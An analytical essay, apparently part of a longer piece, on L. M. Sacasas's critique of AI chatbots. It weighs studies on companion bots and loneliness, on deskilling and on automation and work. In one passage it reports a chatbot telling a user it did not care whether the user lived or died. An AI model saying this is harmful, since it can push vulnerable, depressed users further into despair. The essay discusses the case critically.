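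Sacasas turned to loneliness to explain why people want such a listener. He mentioned Hannah Arendt's view that loneliness creates the conditions for totalitarianism, and acknowledged that people can debate how much worse loneliness has become. He also drew on the critic Navneet Alang, who had caught himself thanking Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, in a hotel room. Alang concluded that people may be looking for an ideal audience, someone who hears and acknowledges them without judging. Sacasas feared that people would increasingly turn to machines to meet this need, and that the machines would "augment, rather than address the problem of loneliness".

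### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Researchers have since tested this prediction, and the largest experiment supports him. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those who talked to a chatbot enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they reported more loneliness, more depressive feelings and less satisfaction with life than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

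UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student they did not know, a second chatted with "Sam", a bot built to be a caring friend, and a third wrote a single sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal, although students reported less negative mood after talking to the bot.

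Neither trial used a commercial companion app. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested one, Replika, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They recruited 183 people, of whom 155 finished, and had them either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or on a general measure of social health.

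Their results also refine Sacasas's idea that loneliness primes people to treat a machine as a person. The participants who were loneliest at the start were no more likely than others to see Replika as humanlike, but those who said they wanted company or support at that moment were. Loneliness and wanting company are not the same, since people who have been lonely for years may stop looking for anyone. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores did not show this benefit.

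*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026, provides evidence on the other side. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and the benefit recurred over a week of use. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit, which fits Alang's ideal audience very well. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but such a result is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

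These findings conflict less than they seem to, because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt around the time of each conversation, whereas Fréget and colleagues looked at people's lives after a month. A chatbot could ease a bad evening and still, over many evenings, replace phone calls or dinners with other people. The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. It may be better than nothing for a housebound widow of 85 but worse than the company available to a student in a building full of other students. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, raised this possibility.

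Studies of heavy users are harder to interpret, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Those who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting points. But participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused these differences, and the study had no comparison group that went without the chatbot.

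*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who look to AI companions for emotional support. This is also a correlation, though it concerns the people Sacasas worries about most.

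His prediction has held up fairly well, considering that he made it in early 2023 with almost no data. None of the three trials that compared a chatbot with some other activity for two weeks or more found that it reduced loneliness, and the largest found an increase. These trials do not establish that companions harm most users, and the most isolated people remain the least studied in trials of this kind. That gap is serious because, according to Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), the popular companion services together have hundreds of millions of users.

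### Control without an encounter

When Black Roberts compared chatbots to the idols in Isaiah, Sacasas developed the comparison in psychological terms. He said an idol works as an interface through which the worshipper hopes to summon or appease a god. He sees something similar in people who text to avoid the risks of a phone call or a meeting. He thinks they want an encounter but fear it, so they settle for an imitation they can manage.

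The UBC study offers some support for this. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. The trial did not test that idea, but it would explain why a stranger with ordinary manners helped more than a tireless chatbot. The Replika case fits less well. Its users may have wanted a relationship they could control, but they discovered that Luka controlled it when the company changed the product.

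Sacasas returned to chatbots in December 2024 as Keith Plummer's guest on the Defragmenting podcast. In the 56-minute episode, *When AI Means Artificial Intimacy* (2024), they discussed the problems that arise as people get used to treating computers as suitable conversation partners. They also talked about the Christian study center movement and how Sacasas became interested in technology and theology.

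On Plough, Sacasas had discussed Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. A journalist could not get similar answers from LaMDA until Lemoine coached her in how to address it. Sacasas saw this as an old pattern in which people make themselves legible to a machine to get what they want from it. The episode also weakens Lemoine's claim, because a system's talk about its inner life is poor evidence that it has one if users must be coached to elicit it.

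Mommsen was not convinced that this was a problem. He said everyone had learned to phrase questions for Google, and that didn't seem so tragic. Sacasas replied that people using a search engine know they are looking for what others have written, but with a chatbot they can start to believe that something understands them. He did not think this was worth much worry. Newer models also handle ordinary speech far better than LaMDA did, so people have less need to learn a special way of talking.

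Sacasas took the danger to vulnerable people more seriously. Mommsen described an exchange in which a chatbot told a user that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Sacasas answered that a healthy person might laugh this off, but someone already caught in a depressive inner monologue might not. An agreeable chatbot, which gives users the nonjudgmental listener they want, may be a more common hazard than a hostile one. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, and leave a person a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

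## Inevitability, lost skills and human agency

Sacasas coined the phrase "Borg Complex" on his old blog for the rhetoric that resisting a new technology is futile. The name refers to the *Star Trek* villains who announce that "resistance is futile" before absorbing whoever they meet. In August 2024, Sacasas and his host on The Gradient discussed the phrase and stories of inevitability for about ten minutes, just after talking about what happens when people outsource their skills.

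In *what should we be doing for ourselves*, an episode of The Examined Life, the host, Kenny Primrose, asked whether a whole society had ever turned down a technology. Sacasas offered Google Glass, the computerised glasses Google began selling to early users in 2013. He remembered the chief executive of Evernote, a software company, predicting that within five years life without such glasses would seem barbaric. The public disliked them and the product failed. Sacasas allowed that the technology may just have been immature, and that the smart glasses Meta makes with Ray-Ban seem to be doing better. Those have since sold in the millions, so the public may only have delayed the technology. Still, the prediction was badly wrong about the date, and Sacasas pointed out that it came from someone with something to sell.

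### Manufactured inevitability

The interview with Sam is undated, but Sacasas gave it soon after publishing the essay "Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage". The day before, he had opened Gmail and found it offering to summarise his conversations and finish his sentences. He had asked for neither feature and had to hunt through the settings to turn them off. Unlike the Borg Complex, which is a way of talking, manufactured inevitability is something a company does to its product. Companies put AI everywhere, and people who keep coming across it conclude that it was inevitable.

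He made the same point on a panel at the 2026 Understory Festival, transcribed in Comment, a magazine he contributes to. The moderator, Adam Kronk, had been writing about Simone Weil in Google Docs when he paused to think, and the program immediately offered to write with Google's AI. Sacasas said the prompt "didn't have to be that way". He cited Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, who called the myth of inevitability a tranquilliser of the conscience. If a technology was inevitable, the people who profit from it need not answer for the harm it does.

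When a company switches a feature on by default, users have to do the work of refusing it, and the company can count everyone who never found the setting as a satisfied customer. This is a better complaint than saying that nobody asked for the feature, which is weak by itself because nobody asked for spam filters either.

Sacasas also told Sam that once a tool is in general use, nobody can reverse its spread, and people have to cope with a world that contains it. He based his explanation on the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of "technological momentum". People can steer a system while it is young, but after they have built infrastructure around it, they find it hard to work without it or against it.

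The two positions are compatible, because the first is about tools that companies are still introducing and the second is about tools people already depend on. Hughes also helps explain why a company would manufacture inevitability. Every office that reorganises its work around automatic summaries adds to the momentum, so the sales claim that the tools are inevitable gradually becomes true.

The genie is a poor image for this, though, because momentum makes change difficult but not impossible. Governments have removed technologies from general use before, including leaded petrol, although that took decades and drivers had a substitute. So Sacasas concedes more than Hughes's argument requires. His position also leads to a problem that the philosopher David Collingridge described in 1980, which is that a technology is easiest to refuse early on, when people know least about its effects. By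 the time anyone can show that automatic summaries have made office workers worse readers, the office may depend on those summaries.

### Does AI prop up failing institutions?

Sacasas told Sam that AI is "a fundamentally conservative technology". Weizenbaum had argued that computers arrived in the second half of the twentieth century just in time to rescue large bureaucracies that could no longer manage their paperwork. Without computers, people might have had to reorganise those institutions or let them go. Sacasas thinks AI is now doing the same by keeping old systems running that might otherwise collapse. He thinks a collapse would leave people free to imagine better ways of living.

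Higher education is a difficult case for this claim, as he discussed on the Comment panel. He said that AI is apocalyptic in the literal sense, because it reveals what was already wrong. In his account, students had spent years meeting requirements to get into a good university, where they expected to earn a credential that would admit them to adult life. The work already seemed like a formality to them, so they naturally used chatbots once they had access to them. He finds some hope in this, since universities can no longer hide the problem. He also meets students who want something else and who come to the study center every week for twelve weeks to read *Crime and Punishment*.

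This sounds like the opposite of what he told Sam, because here AI is disrupting an institution's routine. Both descriptions could be right. If a student has a chatbot write an essay and an overworked lecturer has another chatbot mark it, the university can still award degrees that employers demand. AI would then have preserved the credential while ruining the teaching, which is roughly what Weizenbaum would have expected. But the claim that AI is conservative is hard to test if it covers both institutions that carry on as before and institutions whose main activity collapses. A testable version would specify which part of the institution AI preserves. For universities, one could check whether employers keep asking for degrees.

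Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free, is a clearer counterexample. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that activity there fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Stack Overflow had rules and a reputation for rudeness, but it depended on people helping strangers with a skill they had learned, so it was close to what Illich wanted and not a lifeless bureaucracy. AI seems to have weakened it quickly, while universities and tax offices still exist.

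Sacasas also says very little about who would be harmed by a collapse. If a benefits office stops working, its claimants lose their rent money long before anyone imagines a better form of life. He is usually alert to such harms, and conceded in the pandemic interview that talk of "opportunity" can be naive.

### From experts to machines

At the end of the Plough episode, Susannah Black Roberts proposed a "stay human movement", whose members would keep writing essays and making art even if AI could do both. She compared it to John Ruskin and William Morris defending handcraft against factories. Sacasas said "count me in", then related AI to Illich's account of people handing the care of themselves and their neighbours to experts and losing the ability to provide it. Now "the experts are machines", he said, but the dynamic is basically the same. He argued that nobody would accept an offer to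 give up part of what makes them human, so the offer is always presented as convenience, or as more time for truly human things that the seller never quite names.

Sacasas's standard example of deskilling is GPS. It makes each trip easier, and the driver feels more capable. After enough trips, many people cannot cross their own town without it, and Sacasas told Sam that they lose confidence and satisfaction along with the skill. The loss is hard to notice because no single trip does any harm, so a person who judges GPS one trip at a time will always approve of it.

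The comparison with Illich's experts is less exact than Sacasas makes it sound. Illich objected to professions partly because they monopolised knowledge and told people what they needed. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot what an eviction notice means, and may understand the law a little better afterwards. The answer may be wrong, and she may grow dependent on a company instead of a profession. But she had no skill to lose, and her realistic alternative was to go without help. On Plough, Sacasas mentioned people using chatbots to fill out forms and generate lawsuits against spammers, but he did not consider whether such uses weaken the comparison.

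### What is it good for a person to do?

On The Examined Life, Sacasas offered his own test, which is to ask what it is good for people to do even though a machine might do it just as well. He thinks people usually look only at the output and don't care how it is produced. Albert Borgmann's example of heating a house illustrates what they miss. With a hearth, people chop the wood, carry it in and keep the fire going, and the family gathers round it, while central heating only requires somebody to set a thermostat. Borgmann called the hearth a focal thing and the heating system a device. Sacasas stressed that Borgmann was not telling everyone to install a fireplace, and that households will reasonably make different choices.

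Sacasas said he often finds out what he thinks by writing a bad first draft, so a writer who has AI produce the draft and then revises it skips that thinking. When his children wanted to help with dinner, he was a little frustrated at first because they slowed him down, but then realised that cooking together let him talk with his daughter and teach her. He doubts that labour-saving devices save as much labour as promised, and cited Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, a history of household technology. Email was quicker than posting a letter, so people now send far more emails than they did letters.

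He told Sam that if his daughter gave him a rough picture of their living room, he would not tell her that she could have prompted DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He said she would have enjoyed making it and would get better if she kept drawing. He quoted G. K. Chesterton's line that anything worth doing is worth doing badly.

The example is lovely but easy, because nobody needs the drawing. When a radiologist reads a scan, the radiologist benefits from the practice, but it is the patient who needs the result. The patient would be right to object if a hospital kept a less accurate human reader because reading scans was good for the reader. Sacasas's question works best for things people do for themselves, or for others who care who did them. His case was strong when he told Primrose that in caring for infants and the old, "the labor is the point", though he immediately acknowledged that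 societies have often divided that labour unjustly between men and women.

Two other recent conversations took up the same question. *Mike Secasas on the Question of the Human*, from New Books in Science, Technology, and Society, records a live event at Virginia Tech's Bradley Study Center, where Sacasas and the historian Lee Vinsel each gave a talk and then compared their views. Sacasas spoke about the question of the human, which he suggested may be more interesting than how to define technology. On the Comment panel, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan said that before ChatGPT she would have let students answer that humans are special because they solve maths problems and make art, and that this answer is now simply false. Sacasas hesitated to agree. He granted that chatbots can generate words, even words of love, but called the result a simulation with "no self there". He added that he does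 not fully understand how the models work, and that "parrots" is probably no longer the best description of them. This was more cautious than his 2023 account of prediction machines.

### Evidence that AI erodes skill

Most of what Sacasas says about skill rests on anecdote, but researchers have begun to measure the effect. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

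These were experienced doctors, so if AI caused the drop, it weakened an established skill within months. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the centres carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the difference. The study also changes the argument about the radiologist, because the patient does not care whether practice is good for the doctor's character but has every reason to care whether the doctor can still find a tumour when the software is down.

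*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) gives firmer evidence about cause, from an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised maths with their usual materials alone, with a plain chat version of GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld answers. The plain version raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain version scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had never had AI.

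This is very close to Illich's distinction between tools that train their users and tools that replace them, and it supports what Sacasas says about GPS and maps. But the same model caused the harm in one version and avoided most of it in the other, so "AI" is too broad a name for the cause. The tutor isn't a strong case for AI either, because its users did extremely well in practice but gained nothing extra in the exam.

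Sacasas already uses one AI tool in a way these results support. He told the Comment panel that he keeps his smartphone only for Merlin, an app that identifies birds by their song. Using it has taught him to listen, and he hopes to teach his children well enough that they won't need it. He called it a crutch that he means to set aside. People can test their dependence on almost any tool by putting it away for a week and seeing what they can still do.

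### Wages without work

In a December 2020 interview for Hope in Source, well before ChatGPT, Sacasas said he would have liked to ask Illich about work in an automated society. He found the two answers people were offering to technological unemployment, a universal basic income and advice to learn to code, "incredibly inadequate". Basic income treats work as something people can lose without harm as long as the money keeps coming. He thinks people need work that is humane and partly under their own direction, and he connected the lack of it with suicide in places that had lost their industries.

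Those places lost wages and work at the same time, so they cannot show which loss did the damage. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separated the two in an experiment with 745 people in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. One group received paid work, another received about the same money without working, and a third received neither. Work improved people's wellbeing, but money alone did not. Two-thirds of the workers said they would carry on without pay. Camp residents have few other ways to fill a day, so the result may not apply to laid-off workers who have more to do. But it is good evidence for his claim that a wage does not replace everything a job provides. It is weaker evidence for his further claim that the work should be self-directed, since the researchers designed the job.

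### The drill across the street

Sacasas's remedies are small and local. He told Sam about a piece by Douglas Rushkoff, who suggests borrowing a neighbour's drill instead of buying one. The neighbour may come over to help, and the two end up with a finished job and a shared memory. Sacasas sees no conflict here between skill and dependence, because borrowing a drill depends on someone nearby owning one and knowing how to use it.

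For larger decisions, Sacasas looks to the Amish, whose process he described on The Examined Life. Some members try a new device in a limited way while the others watch. The community then adopts it, adopts it with clear limits or refuses it. He admits that most people lack such communities, so he proposed using the ones they do have, such as a school board, a church or a neighbourhood. Sullivan gave the Comment panel an example of this kind of group decision, a resolution passed by Notre Dame students asking for no AI in the university's general education courses.

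Schools are his most promising suggestion, because children who give up phones as a class don't lose touch with friends the way a child who gives one up alone does. But more than half of US states have now passed laws or policies restricting phones in schools, which suggests that local deliberation often needs help from a legislature. Sacasas does not object to such help, but he told Primrose, as he had argued in 2020, that individuals cannot wait for it.

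Primrose did not press him very hard, so Sacasas mostly raised the objections himself. When people ask whether he wants a life without penicillin, he answers that the point is never to go back. He says early modern technology rid people of terrible things, and it made sense that nobody stopped to ask what else they were losing. He wants to know what they can now recover. This answers the charge of nostalgia but leaves open which skills to let go. Hauling water from a well took effort and brought people together, but few people miss it. His answer that the right mix varies from family to family is sensible but doesn't help a family choose.

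He also says repeatedly that people differ in how much freedom they have to choose, and that society should give more people that freedom. This is the closest he comes to addressing the objection that tools help those who never had access to a skilled person. It is a hard answer for the tenant with the eviction notice, who would have to wait for a fairer society.

Sacasas answers the objection about competition least well. Jeremy Cowart, a photographer on the Comment panel, said he was losing work because agencies, brands and people who need a headshot now use AI. He decided he had to embrace it and has been building his own AI tools. Sacasas understands the history of this problem. He told Primrose that the Luddites did not hate machines, and might have accepted them on terms that respected their labour and let them feed their families. He also said that individuals alone have no leverage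 against a corporation. But a freelance photographer competes with strangers worldwide, and no school board or church can set terms for those competitors.

At the end of the 2026 panel, Kronk asked what each speaker would do about the feeling of inevitability. Sacasas quoted McLuhan's remark that nothing is inevitable as long as people are willing to contemplate what is happening. He recommended that people keep gathering to worship, eat, read and talk, because dealing with other people is a skill they lose when everything is delivered to their door. He expects any larger change to take generations.

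Illich was less patient. In *Tools for Conviviality*, he warned that the growth of mass production can destroy a society when it extinguishes people's free use of their natural abilities or isolates them from one another. Sacasas fears the same harms from AI. Illich concluded that corporate endeavours that threaten society in this way "cannot be tolerated". Stopping them requires authority, which people don't gain by having dinner together, even though the dinners do them good.
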